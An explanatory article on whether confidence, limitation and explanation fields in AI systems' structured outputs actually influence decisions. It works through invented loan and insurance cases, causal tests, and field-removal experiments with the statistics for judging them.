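# Do the Confidence and Limitation Fields in AI Outputs Affect the Decisions They Accompany?

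## What confidence and limitation fields are, and how they can relate to a decision

AI systems that do work such as screening loan applications or sorting insurance claims often return a structured record that contains a decision, a confidence score, a list of limitations and a short explanation. Each named part of the record is a field. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and usually the same model fills in every field.

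A low confidence score may have made the decision it accompanies more cautious, and the system may have taken a stated limitation into account. But the model might have reached the same decision with those fields deleted, and nobody downstream might ever look at them. The record looks identical either way, so finding out requires tests, and those tests need to define carefully what it means for a field to be related to a decision.

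### A loan-screening record

Take an invented bank that uses a language model to screen applications for personal loans. For one applicant the model returns this:

```
{
  "explanation": "Debt payments already take 41% of monthly income, and the applicant missed two card payments last year.",
  "decision": "decline",
  "confidence": 80,
  "limitations": "No payslips on file; the income figure comes from the applicant."
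}
```

A field's reader is any program, model or person that takes the field as input to a later step, and different fields may have different readers. Ordinary code might read the confidence, sending the case to a loan officer if it is below 70 and otherwise sending the bank's letter automatically. A second language model might read the explanation and turn it into that letter. The loan officer has the whole record on a screen but may not read as far as the line about payslips. If the bank just stores the limitations, they might have no reader. dottxt's *Chain of thought*, a page of a software vendor's documentation, recommends a similar record with a label, supporting evidence, a short summary of the decision and a confidence score, so that an application can send low-confidence cases to human review and approve the rest automatically.

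The bank's process contains several decisions. The model chooses between "approve" and "decline", the code determines whether a person will look at the case, and the officer decides whether the bank lends. A confidence of 80 could have no effect on the model's decision but determine the code's, so whether a field matters depends on which decision is meant. A field is inert for a given decision if removing or altering it leaves that decision unchanged.

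### How a model writes the record

A language model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prompt, the application and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it, and the step repeats. (This makes the model a reader of its own earlier fields, which is why their order matters.)

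The developer defines the field names beforehand in a schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each one holds. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that, after every token, the software determines which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema specifies a number for the confidence field, the model has to write a number after the field's name. The model cannot skip the field either. According to OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, developers must mark every field as required, though they can allow "null" as a value. The record therefore contains a number whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it. The schema guarantees only the form of the record, and OpenAI warns that the values may still contain mistakes.

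People use "confidence" for two different numbers here, which Kim and Kang (2026) distinguish by source in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbal or verbalized confidence, is the figure the model reports in words or digits, such as the 80 in the record. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which a researcher reads from the model's output distribution. Suppose the model assigned a probability of 0.94 to "decline" and 0.06 to "approve" at the point where it had to give the decision. The token probability of the decision is then 0.94, which the record doesn't include.

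If an answer runs to several tokens, someone has to combine their probabilities. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a conventional method, which multiplies them:

P(answer) = P(a₁ | x, r) × P(a₂ | x, r, a₁) × …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, x is the input, and r is any reasoning the model has already written. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Multiplying the probabilities penalises long answers, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which is about 0.85 for the same two tokens.

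The 0.94 is the probability of "decline" given r, an explanation that already lists heavy debts and missed payments. "Decline" is the natural next word after that explanation, even if the case looked doubtful at first. The same word would generally have a different token probability after a different text.

Stated confidence has token probabilities of its own, which makes the two numbers easy to confuse. *ConfTuner* (2025) treats the stated figure as a token that the model picks from the set 0 to 100, with a probability attached to each. In the loan case, the model might have given 80 a probability of 0.5, 50 a probability of 0.4, and 90 a probability of 0.1. The record shows only the 80. If the model generated the number again, there would be a 40% chance of a 50, and the bank's code would then send the case to a loan officer. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence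 Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities of the individual digits to calculate a continuous estimate, instead of relying on the single number the model wrote. For the invented figures here, the weighted average is 69, just under the bank's cut-off.

A token probability measures how strongly the model favored a word, while a stated confidence is text about how likely the decision is to be right. The two may agree, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees it.

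### What it takes for a field to affect a decision

Whether a field affects a decision is a causal question. A standard way to make it precise is to ask whether the decision changes when someone changes the field and holds everything else fixed. Philosophers and statisticians call such a change an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the right sort of change as "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the thing someone changed. At the bank, a tester could replace the 80 in the record above with 30, leave the application and the other three fields alone, and pass the record on. If the case now goes to the loan officer, the confidence field affected where it went.

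Many changes fail this standard. Adding "be cautious" to the prompt might lower the confidence scores and also cause more refusals, without the scores affecting the refusals. A tester can also bias the experiment by assigning low scores to applications that look weak, because those would have done badly anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a barometer. If an experimenter sets the dial by hand based on the air pressure, the dial will still predict storms, but setting it at random removes that correlation.

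A field can also change a decision merely because someone asked for it. Adding a confidence field to the schema might make the model more careful overall, so that it declines a few extra applications whatever numbers it then writes. The effect of asking is the change in a decision caused by requesting the field at all. The effect of the value is the change caused by the field's content, with everything else held fixed. Psychologists call the effect of asking "reactivity" when collecting confidence ratings from people alters the decisions they are rating (Double and Birney, 2024, *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*). Drug trials involve a similar pair of effects, since patients may recover because they were given a pill, even when the drug in it does nothing.

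Deleting the confidence field and rerunning the application removes both the request for a confidence score and the number itself, so either could be responsible if the decision changes. Replacing 80 with 30 changes only the number. The number can also have an effect when the request has none. The bank's routing code, for example, reacts to a 30 even if asking for a confidence score never changed an "approve" to a "decline".

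### Four possible relations

Suppose an auditor receives a spreadsheet of 1,000 past cases, with one column for the model's decision and one for its stated confidence. The model declined 300 of the 400 applications with confidence below 70 (75%) and 120 of the other 600 (20%). Low confidence may have made the model decline, but other explanations also fit this pattern. The table lists these explanations and what would happen under each if a tester overwrote one field by hand and let the model continue from there.

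| Relation | How it could come about at the bank | Tester overwrites the confidence | Tester overwrites the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field helps cause the decision | The model writes the number before deciding, and a low number tips it towards "decline" | Decision changes in some cases | Confidence stays the same |
| The decision causes the field | Having written "decline", the model goes on to write a lower number than it would after "approve" | Decision stays the same | Confidence changes |
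| Both come from one internal state | A thin application leaves the model unsure, and that state produces both the low number and the refusal | Decision stays the same | Confidence stays the same |
| There is no connection | The model writes numbers out of habit, unrelated to the case | Decision stays the same | Confidence stays the same |

A gap of 75% against 20% is too large to be chance in 1,000 cases, so the spreadsheet rules out "no connection". It can't show which of the remaining possibilities is true, since each would produce the same two columns. In the record printed above, the confidence comes after the decision and so can't have influenced it, but a spreadsheet doesn't preserve that order. The general principle goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. According to *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two events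 occur together more often than they would by chance, the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or some earlier third thing causes both.

The entry again uses a barometer to illustrate a common cause. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and often brings a storm. If the pressure falls while the barometer is broken, the storm is just as likely. In Reichenbach's terms, the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, which means that someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the weather from the mercury. If an internal state of a model causes both its confidence and its decision in this way, someone who could observe that state directly would learn nothing more about the decision from the number in the record. The confidence field then has no effect on the model's decision, but it can still be informative, as a barometer is, and a loan officer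 might do well to look at it.

A missing correlation would also prove little. If a model writes 85 on every application, its confidence score can't correlate with the decisions, but the bank's code would still treat a case differently if someone changed its 85 to 40.

Real systems can combine these relations. For example, one internal state might produce both the decision and the confidence number, and the number might then determine who reviews the case. The explanation and limitations fields may also relate to the decision differently than the confidence field does, so a tester has to overwrite each field separately.

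### Calibrated, faithful and used

Banks and researchers often judge a confidence score by its calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the decisions given 80% confidence are right. A second, hypothetical bank runs the same kind of model but has no routing code. It files the confidence score and sends every letter automatically. A panel of senior underwriters reviews 1,000 of its cases, and a decision counts as right if the panel agrees with it. Then a tester replaces every confidence score with a random number and reruns every step after the model writes its record.

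| Stated confidence | Cases | Right decisions | Share right | Letters that changed after the tester replaced the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 0 |

The calibration is perfect, but the bank got no benefit from it because the letters went out regardless of the confidence score. The model made 210 wrong decisions, 80 of them in the 200 cases at 60% confidence. A loan officer who reviewed only those cases, a fifth of the total, would have had a chance to catch more than a third of the errors.

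The table also doesn't show whether the scores are faithful. A report is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. For a confidence score, researchers usually take this to mean that the score matches the model's internal certainty about that answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is confident in an answer as one that would probably give it again if asked again. The paper also uses an example to show how much faithfulness differs from calibration. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

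The second bank's model could be doing a more elaborate version of the same thing. Perhaps it writes 60 for self-employed applicants, 80 for salaried ones and 90 for civil servants, and its accuracy in those groups happens to match. The number would then not depend on how uncertain the model was about a particular application. Calibration can't reveal this because it is measured across all the applications together. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a separate measure, which takes the gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and how certain the model is internally, averages the gaps over a response, and subtracts the result from 1. This measure ignores correctness, so a model that is internally certain and sounds decisive would score well even if it were wrong half the time.

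A field can also be in use without being calibrated or faithful. The first bank's code would still route cases by the numbers it received if they were random. Limitation statements raise similar problems, though calibration doesn't apply to them. "No payslips on file" may be true of the application but have made no difference to the model's decision or to anything the bank did afterwards.

Anyone who approves or audits such decisions needs to know which of these properties a field has. A loan officer who sees an 80 and a note about payslips may assume that the system weighed both. An auditor may list the second bank's confidence field as a safeguard when it isn't one. Explanation fields can also matter legally. US lenders have to tell applicants why they turned them down, and under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the rule, the stated reasons must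 "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A bank that pastes the explanation field into its refusal letters needs that field to be faithful. If debt and missed payments weren't what led the model to "decline", the letter is wrong, even if both facts about the applicant are true.

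## Finding out what reads the field

The easiest way to learn whether a field matters is to trace it through the system before running any experiment. An auditor lists every field in the record, finds out what produces each one, and looks for everything that reads it. A field that nothing reads can't affect anything downstream, so it needs no further testing. A field that something reads might have an effect, but the component that reads it may ignore the value or respond only to values that never occur.

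### Listing producers and readers

A field's value can come from the model, from the serving software (the program that runs the model and returns its output) or from a fixed template, and the field's name often doesn't show which. *Confidence Scores*, a documentation page from Extend, a company that extracts data from invoices and similar documents, describes two scores that can accompany the same extracted value. One comes from the language model's token probabilities. The other comes from the optical character recognition (OCR) system, which turns an image of a page into text, and measures how reliably that system recognized the characters. A clean scan could get a high OCR score even if the language model then picked the wrong number from the page.

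Template text is easier to assess. If the hypothetical bank adds "This assessment was prepared with AI" to every record, that sentence can't explain why two applicants got different results.

Readers of the field take longer to find, because searching the code for "confidence" will turn up the line that compares it with 70 but miss any code that passes on the whole record without naming its fields. If a prompt includes the whole record, the next model reads every field in it. Dashboards, alerts and exported spreadsheets may also use the field under another name. A log only stores the field, so the auditor has to find out who or what uses the log. For example, if the bank trains its next model on old records, a field that affected nothing this year could affect decisions next year.

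For the bank, the finished list might look like this:

| Field | Producer | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Model, before the decision | The same model as it writes the rest of the record; the model that writes the letter; the loan officer, if the case gets that far |
| Decision | Model | The same model as it writes the later fields; the code that sends the letter; the loan officer, if the case gets that far |
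| Confidence | Model, after the decision | The same model as it writes the limitations; the routing code; the loan officer, if the case gets that far |
| Limitations | Model, last | The loan officer, if the case gets that far |
| AI notice | Fixed template | The applicant |

The applicant without payslips got a confidence score of 80, above the bank's cut-off of 70, so the letter went out automatically and nobody saw the note about the missing payslips. People read the limitations field only when the confidence score is low, which the bank may not have realized when it added the field.

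Some confidence fields go unused until the customer writes code to read them. Box, a file-storage company, can return a score for each value its AI extracts from a document, and suggests accepting values scored 0.90 or above and reviewing those below 0.70. But according to its documentation, acting on the scores requires custom code that compares them with the thresholds and sends low-scoring values to a review queue. A company that requests the scores but never writes that code has no gate, meaning no rule that acts on them.

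### Which fields came first

The model wrote the bank's record in the order explanation, decision, confidence, limitations, so neither the 80 nor the note about payslips existed when it picked "decline". For any model that writes from left to right, a field written after the decision can't affect that decision in the same pass. It can still affect later text. The 80 may have influenced how the model worded the limitations, and every field can affect a letter written after the record.

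The same restriction applies when a model reads a finished record as part of a prompt. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) explains that the model then processes all the positions in the text together, but a mask blocks each position from using later ones. Processing the positions together therefore doesn't change which text each one can use.

An auditor should check the order of the fields in the model's raw output, because other programs may rearrange them. If the bank's database sorts them alphabetically, "confidence" appears above "decision" even though the model wrote the decision first. The auditor should also check for loops that send output back to the model. Suppose the bank's code returned every record with a confidence below 50 to the model with an instruction to reconsider. The confidence score would then come before the second decision and could affect it.

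Many models reason in text before they write the record, which makes the order of the fields harder to interpret. If the reasoning includes "there are no payslips, so it is safer to decline", the limitations field at the end would repeat something that influenced the decision. The order can therefore show that a late field didn't cause the decision, but not that the field's content played no part in it. It makes sense to list the reasoning as a separate first field, and to save it if the provider makes it available.

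Asking for a field in the prompt or schema may also affect the model's decision, even when the field comes after the decision and its value can't influence it. For example, a model asked for limitations might choose the answer that will be easier to defend.

Some evidence that requests can do this comes from a new kind of model that doesn't write text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the first of these "decision models" for the company TypeSafe AI in September. A user sends Jev some text with one or more questions about it, and Jev returns numbers for yes/no questions, choices between options and ratings (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Other companies soon released similar models that anyone can download.

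*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited seven of the downloadable models. In one test, Delaunay sent 900 texts with a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question, first in separate requests and then together. Asking both at once changed 15.2% of the multiple-choice answers from Nimble-9B and 13.7% of the yes/no answers from Clef-27B. Identical requests gave identical results, so the changes were not repeat noise (how often a decision changes when the identical prompt is run again). These models also return their answers without writing them out, so neither answer could have served as input to the other, and the presence of the second question was enough to cause the changes.

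Four of the seven models changed fewer than 0.5% of their answers, so the effect depends heavily on the model. It also depends on which question is added. On a smaller set of 450 texts, adding the yes/no question changed 11.1% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers, but adding "Is the text written in English?" changed only 0.4%. The added questions in this audit asked for other judgments, not for confidence or limitations. To find out whether requesting those fields changes a particular system's decisions, someone has to rerun the same cases without the request.

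### A confidence field the software calculates

The decision models in Delaunay's audit also return a confidence score, and it's natural to assume that the model produced it. All seven ran on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Delaunay compared the score with the probabilities the models gave their options and found that Ollama calculates it from those probabilities alone. With K options, the formula in version 0.40.16 is:

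confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely option. The formula gives 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all its probability on one. For a fixed number of options, it ranks cases in the same order as p_max, so it adds no information about the model's uncertainty beyond p_max. The model's choice also comes from those probabilities, so they are a common cause of the decision and the confidence score.

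Three small releases earlier, in version 0.40.13, the software used a different formula:

confidence = 1 − H(p) / ln K, where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. In Delaunay's example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 to three options. The older version reports a confidence of 0.632, and the newer one 0.844. If the bank used this model with a cut-off of 0.70, the same application would go to a loan officer before the update and straight to an automatic letter after it, even though the model and its probabilities were identical. The list of producers should therefore include the version of the serving software. Delaunay tested only Ollama, and other software, including TypeSafe's own service for Jev, may calculate the score differently.

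The number of options also changes what a cut-off means. Under the newer formula, a confidence of 0.70 corresponds to a top probability of 0.85 with two options and 0.80 with three. Adding a third option, such as "ask for more documents", would lower the bank's standard even if the cut-off stayed the same.

A worse problem arises when later code merges options. Suppose the bank's model chooses between "approve", "decline because of income" and "decline because of credit history", and the bank's code adds together the probabilities of the two kinds of refusal. Ollama has already calculated the confidence from the three original options. The last row below uses the probabilities from Delaunay's example, and the probabilities in the other two are invented.

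| Approve | Decline, income | Decline, credit history | Decision after merging | Probability of that decision | Confidence field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Decline | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Approve | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Decline | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The model assigns almost all of its probability to declining the first applicant and is uncertain only about the reason, but the confidence field is just 0.25. The second case is much less clear, yet its confidence field is 0.55. A bank with time to review only one of them would pick the wrong one if it chose by the confidence field.

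Delaunay measured the damage on HANS, a benchmark in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models chose between three options, but HANS has only two labels, so Delaunay merged two of the options. Delaunay then compared how well the confidence field and the merged probability worked for abstaining, which means declining to answer the least confident cases. Lower scores are better, and zero means that every wrong answer ranks below every right one. For the model Tev1-0.8B, the confidence field scored 0.191 and the merged probability 0.136. The confidence field did worse for all seven models on HANS, but there was no difference on two tasks that kept all three options.

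### Gates that never act

Finding code that reads a field doesn't prove that the field ever changes anything. Take an invented insurer whose model recommends paying or rejecting each claim and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The code contains a gate:

```
if confidence < 0.60:
    send_to_claims_handler(claim)
```

An auditor who traces the field will find this reader, and the insurer can truthfully tell a regulator that its system sends low-confidence claims to a person. The logged values from the last 5,000 claims show how often that happens:

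```
Confidence     Claims    (each # is 100 claims)
below 0.60          0    
0.60 to 0.79        0    
0.80              900    #########
0.85            1,700    #################
0.90            1,500    ###############
0.95              800    ########
1.00              100    #
```

The gate has never been triggered. The model always reports confidence of at least 0.80, so the insurer could delete both lines of code without changing the outcome of any of these claims. Seeing this clearly takes a histogram of the scores, or at least their minimum, because the average of about 0.88 would be possible even if many claims were below 0.60.

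If a tester overwrote one of these scores with 0.30, the gate would send the claim to a person. The field can therefore affect the decision, but in practice it doesn't, because the model doesn't produce such scores. A tester who overwrites a score should check whether the model ever produces the new value.

If 0.06% of claims scored below 0.60, a sample of 5,000 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The insurer's sample included none, so the true rate is probably lower, and the gate will probably stay almost unused as long as future claims resemble past ones. A new model or a new type of claim would require a new histogram. Separate histograms for each software version also help, because a combined one can hide a gate that stopped acting after an update.

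The scores in the histogram also clump at a few round numbers. Delaunay saw similar clumping in the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote in its answers. Clumping makes a threshold hard to adjust. The insurer could raise its threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 and still send no claims to a person. At 0.81 it would send 900, or 18%, and at 0.86 it would send 2,600, or 52%.

A gate can also stop working because its field is empty. Extend is phasing out its language-model score, and newer versions of its main extraction software return "null" instead. The company warns that a condition built on that score "will silently never fire on current processors". A customer who wrote such a condition years ago might still have a workflow diagram that shows it sending documents to manual review, even though it no longer sends any.

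Missing values can also send everything to review. Extend's sample code for the OCR score treats a missing score as 0 and flags anything below 0.9 for review. The score is available only if the customer has turned on citations, so otherwise this code would flag every value. A single line of code can determine whether missing values send everything to review or nothing, so a histogram should count them in a separate bar.

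All of this requires stored values. Box returns confidence scores in the response to each request but doesn't save or log them. A customer who wants a histogram has to start recording the scores and wait until enough cases accumulate.

### Ignoring confidence on purpose

A system's designers may also want a confidence score to have no effect. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy for deciding how much weight an organization should give an AI's recommendations, and tests it on investment decisions. The organization also has a trusted reference process, and what it finally does is a blend of the two:

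action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α is the AI's authority. If the AI recommended putting 80% of a fund in stocks, the reference process recommended 40%, and α were 0.761, the fund would hold about 70% in stocks.

The AI supplies a recommendation, its probabilities for the current state of the market, and a reported confidence. The policy then chooses α to maximize the expected return minus penalties for financial risk, for giving the AI authority while the evidence is uncertain or unstable, for departing from the reference process, and for human intervention. Reported confidence is listed as an input to the policy, but it doesn't appear in the return or in any of the penalties. An auditor who checked only the list of inputs would record that the policy reads the confidence field, so the audit has to trace the field into the calculation.

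Dixon checked this with historical market data. Varying only the reported confidence, from 0.031 to 0.232, left the AI's authority at exactly 0.761. In a second test, Dixon held the confidence at 0.626 and gradually improved the AI's evidence and recommendations from a degraded version to the original. The AI's authority rose from 0.262 to 0.761. This shows that the authority could change, so its constant value in the first test wasn't just a stuck setting.

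The first result follows from the way Dixon built the policy, and the paper proves it as a theorem. The experiment therefore confirms that the software implements the design, but it isn't evidence about confidence scores in general. The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes with the confidence score. A higher score could still affect the AI's authority indirectly if it made the organization revise its beliefs about the market.

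Dixon justifies the design by arguing that a model can report high confidence without being reliable, and that an organization should base its trust on evidence it has validated. It is less clear whether ignoring the score leads to better decisions. In simulations, Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones, including one that set the AI's authority using a confidence threshold. Dixon's policy and the threshold policy had the same average rank for investment performance. Dixon's policy ranked much better on a governance score, but that score rewards the kind of caution the policy was designed to provide.

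The insurer's gate and Dixon's policy both produce the same outcomes when the reported confidence varies within the tested range. This is a problem for the insurer because it expected people to review doubtful claims and nobody did, whereas Dixon intended the score to have no influence. An auditor therefore can't tell from the code alone whether a field that has no effect is a defect. The list of producers and readers needs another column stating what each field is supposed to affect.

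## Removing the field from a model's own output

To learn whether asking for a confidence field changes what its model decides, the bank has to delete the field from its schema and run the same applications again, because tracing can't show this. This experiment, called field removal, is simple, but its results are easy to misread because some of a language model's answers change between runs even when the prompt stays the same.

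### Running the test

The bank could test its confidence field like this:

1. Pick a sample of past applications, and write down how large a change in the decisions would matter.
2. Copy the prompt and schema. Delete the confidence field from the copy, along with any sentence that mentions it, and leave every other word alone.
3. Run each application three times, twice with the original and once with the copy. Shuffle all the runs together, so that a slow hour at the provider affects both versions equally.
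4. Save every result with the application's number, including the runs that failed.
5. Count the decisions that differ between the two runs of the original. Their share is the repeat noise.
6. Count the decisions that differ between the first run of the original and the copy, subtract the repeat noise, and report the result with an interval.

Repeat noise doesn't disappear at temperature 0, the setting at which the software should always pick the most likely token. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used that setting for three runs and still found some variation, which it attributes to the servers. The paper also shows why step 4 matters. It recorded the outcome of each case but didn't link the outcomes across conditions, so they couldn't be compared case by case.

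Suppose the bank runs 1,000 applications and gets these invented results:

| Compared with the first run | Approve became decline | Decline became approve | Decisions changed | Change in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, run again | 14 | 16 | 30 | +2 |
| Confidence field removed | 41 | 39 | 80 | −2 |

The usual test for yes/no results on the same cases is McNemar's. It ignores the cases that stayed the same and asks whether the changes lean in one direction:

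χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored 2,250 tutoring conversations by two criteria. The verdicts differed in one direction 949 times and in the other 67 times, which gives a χ² of 765.7. The bank's χ² is (41 − 39)² / 80 = 0.05, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

Removing the field did not change the approval rate, but it changed which applicants got loans. The decision changed for 80 applicants, compared with 30 when the model was rerun with nothing altered. A tester who looked only at the approval rate would report that the field has no effect, so the bank should report the number of changed decisions as well as the net shift.

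### Why a non-significant result isn't enough

A test with too few cases can't detect a difference, so failing to find one is not evidence that two versions are equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a model shrunk to save memory is "near-lossless".

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, compared AI ordering agents that had an enforced output schema with ones that had only a prompt. For one model, the semantic score was 1.7 points lower with the schema, a difference that chance would often produce (p = 0.458). But the 95% interval ran from −5.0 to +1.7, so the data are consistent with the schema having no effect and also with it spoiling one extra order in every twenty.

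The remedy is to set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the tester would treat as unimportant. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect below the negative margin and the other to rule out an effect above the positive margin. If both effects are ruled out, the two versions are equivalent within the margin. In practice, this usually means checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits entirely inside the margin.

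The tester has to fix the margin beforehand, because almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. *MisconceptDialogue* compared 15 pairs of conditions, with 530 cases per condition. Only three pairs were equivalent within 5 points, but all 15 were equivalent within 10. A strict margin can also show differences between systems. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a margin of 5 points on 635 paired cases, and one setup passed while another would have needed a margin of 12.

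A difference can also be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models matching puzzles in English and Korean and found detectable differences for four of the models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within its 10-point margin. Whether 4.8 points is small depends on the application. At the bank it would be 48 decisions in every 1,000, so the bank might set its margin at 2 points.

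### A crossword solver without its confidence field

*DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) removed the confidence field from a system that solves British cryptic crosswords. The system sends each clue to several language models, each of which returns an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In October 2026 it solved all seven puzzles of the *Times* Crossword Championship without an error, and finished each round faster than every human competitor.

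In the full prompt, the model writes an explanation, a draft answer, a confidence score with a reason, and then its final answer. The prompt includes an instruction to revise the draft if the confidence assessment reveals a problem. The confidence score comes before the final decision, unlike in the bank's record, so it could influence that decision.

Chatterjee ran 463 clues through three versions of the prompt on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, making 2,778 calls in total. The first version was the full prompt, the second left out the confidence field, the draft answer, and the instruction to revise, and the third asked only for the answer. To isolate the confidence field's effect, Chatterjee compared the second version with a prompt from an earlier session that also left out the draft answer and the instruction to revise, but asked for confidence after the answer.

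| What changed between the two runs | Identical answers, Gemini | Identical answers, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat noise) | 308 of 309 (99.7%) | 347 of 359 (96.7%) |
| Confidence, draft answer and revision instruction removed | 317 of 322 (98.4%) | 350 of 365 (95.9%) |
| Only confidence removed | 307 of 311 (98.7%) | 358 of 370 (96.8%) |

Chatterjee concludes that asking for confidence doesn't alter the answers beyond normal variation. The Claude results fit this well. With Gemini, 5 of 322 answers changed when the confidence field and its accompanying fields were removed, compared with 1 of 309 when the run was repeated unchanged. If removal had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, so a small effect remains possible. Gemini's accuracy didn't change, since two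 answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

The table also leaves out clues on which either run timed out or returned an unreadable answer. The limit was 90 seconds per call for Gemini and 150 for Claude. For Gemini, this excludes 141 of the 463 clues in the same-session comparison, probably the harder ones. When Chatterjee gave Gemini up to 180 seconds on a separate set of calls, only 38% of the answers that took more than 90 seconds were right. If thinking about confidence matters most on hard clues, this comparison would miss much of the effect.

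Counting every clue includes the hard ones again but adds noise from calls that failed to return a usable answer. Gemini got 28 clues right only with the full prompt and 37 only without the confidence field. In 61 of those 65 cases, one of the two calls had failed in this way. The net gain from removing the field is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 5.4.

Timeouts also vary from day to day. Gemini timed out on 25.1% of clues in one session and 19.9% in another with the same prompt, and its score over all clues rose by 3.5 points (p = 0.048). A tester who ran the original one day and the copy without the field the next could have reported this difference as a significant effect of removing the field.

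Another comparison complicates Chatterjee's conclusion. A very short prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence score, and the shortest asked only for the answer, so they differ only in the confidence field. Gemini gave the same answer to both prompts on 324 of 360 clues (90.0%), and Claude on 372 of 397 (93.7%). Gemini's 10% change rate is far above its repeat noise of 0.3%, but that noise was measured with the full prompt. The very short prompt led to more wrong guesses, and guesses probably vary more from run to run. Chatterjee reports no repeat of that prompt, so we can't tell how many of Gemini's 36 changed answers came from removing the field.

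### How many cases a test needs

The Claude comparison shows how the arithmetic works. Removing confidence and its companions changed 15 of 365 answers, or 4.1%, and repeating the prompt changed 12 of 359, or 3.3%. The difference is 0.8 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.041 × 0.959 / 365 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 359) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 95% interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or about −2.0 to 3.5 points. An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which is about −1.5 to 3.1 points. Claude would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2.

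To plan a new test, let p₁ be the repeat noise, d the smallest extra change worth detecting, and p₂ = p₁ + d. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, the number of cases is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For a 2-point change this gives:

| Repeat noise | Cases needed | Calls, at three per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Gemini, full prompt) | 500 | 1,500 |
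| 3.3% (Claude, full prompt) | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 10% | 3,800 | 11,400 |

Showing that Claude's answers are equivalent within 2 points would take a similar number of cases, about 1,400 if the true effect is zero. With about 360 clues, Chatterjee's comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. The two change rates share the same cases and the same first run, so the number of cases needed is usually somewhat lower than these formulas give, because they treat the rates as independent.

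### Answers that stay the same while probabilities move

A field can also affect how strongly a model favors its answer without changing the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 30 openly available models on eight multiple-choice tasks. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the rest were also trained to follow instructions. The models gave their answer before their confidence, so the study tested the effect of asking for confidence rather than the effect of the stated value.

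Accuracy below is scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Probability is the average probability the models assigned to the answer they chose.

| Models and prompt | Accuracy with confidence request | Accuracy without | Probability with confidence request | Probability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, long prompt | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base models, short prompt | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
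| Instruction-tuned models | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

None of the accuracy differences is significant, but the base models became less confident in their answers when the prompt included a request for confidence, and both shifts are far too consistent to be chance. The instruction-tuned models showed no significant shift.

The long prompt probably overstates the effect, because removing its request for a confidence score also removed a paragraph of formatting instructions. The short prompt had no such paragraph, so its 2-point shift is the better estimate. Even in the short prompt, removing the request also removed the confidence scores of 4 and 5 out of 10 in the worked examples, and those middling scores might have made the models more hesitant.

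These are averages, so the kind of swapping in the bank's table could have occurred without changing them. Accuracy was 0.405 both times, so right answers were equally common overall, but the models may have given different answers.

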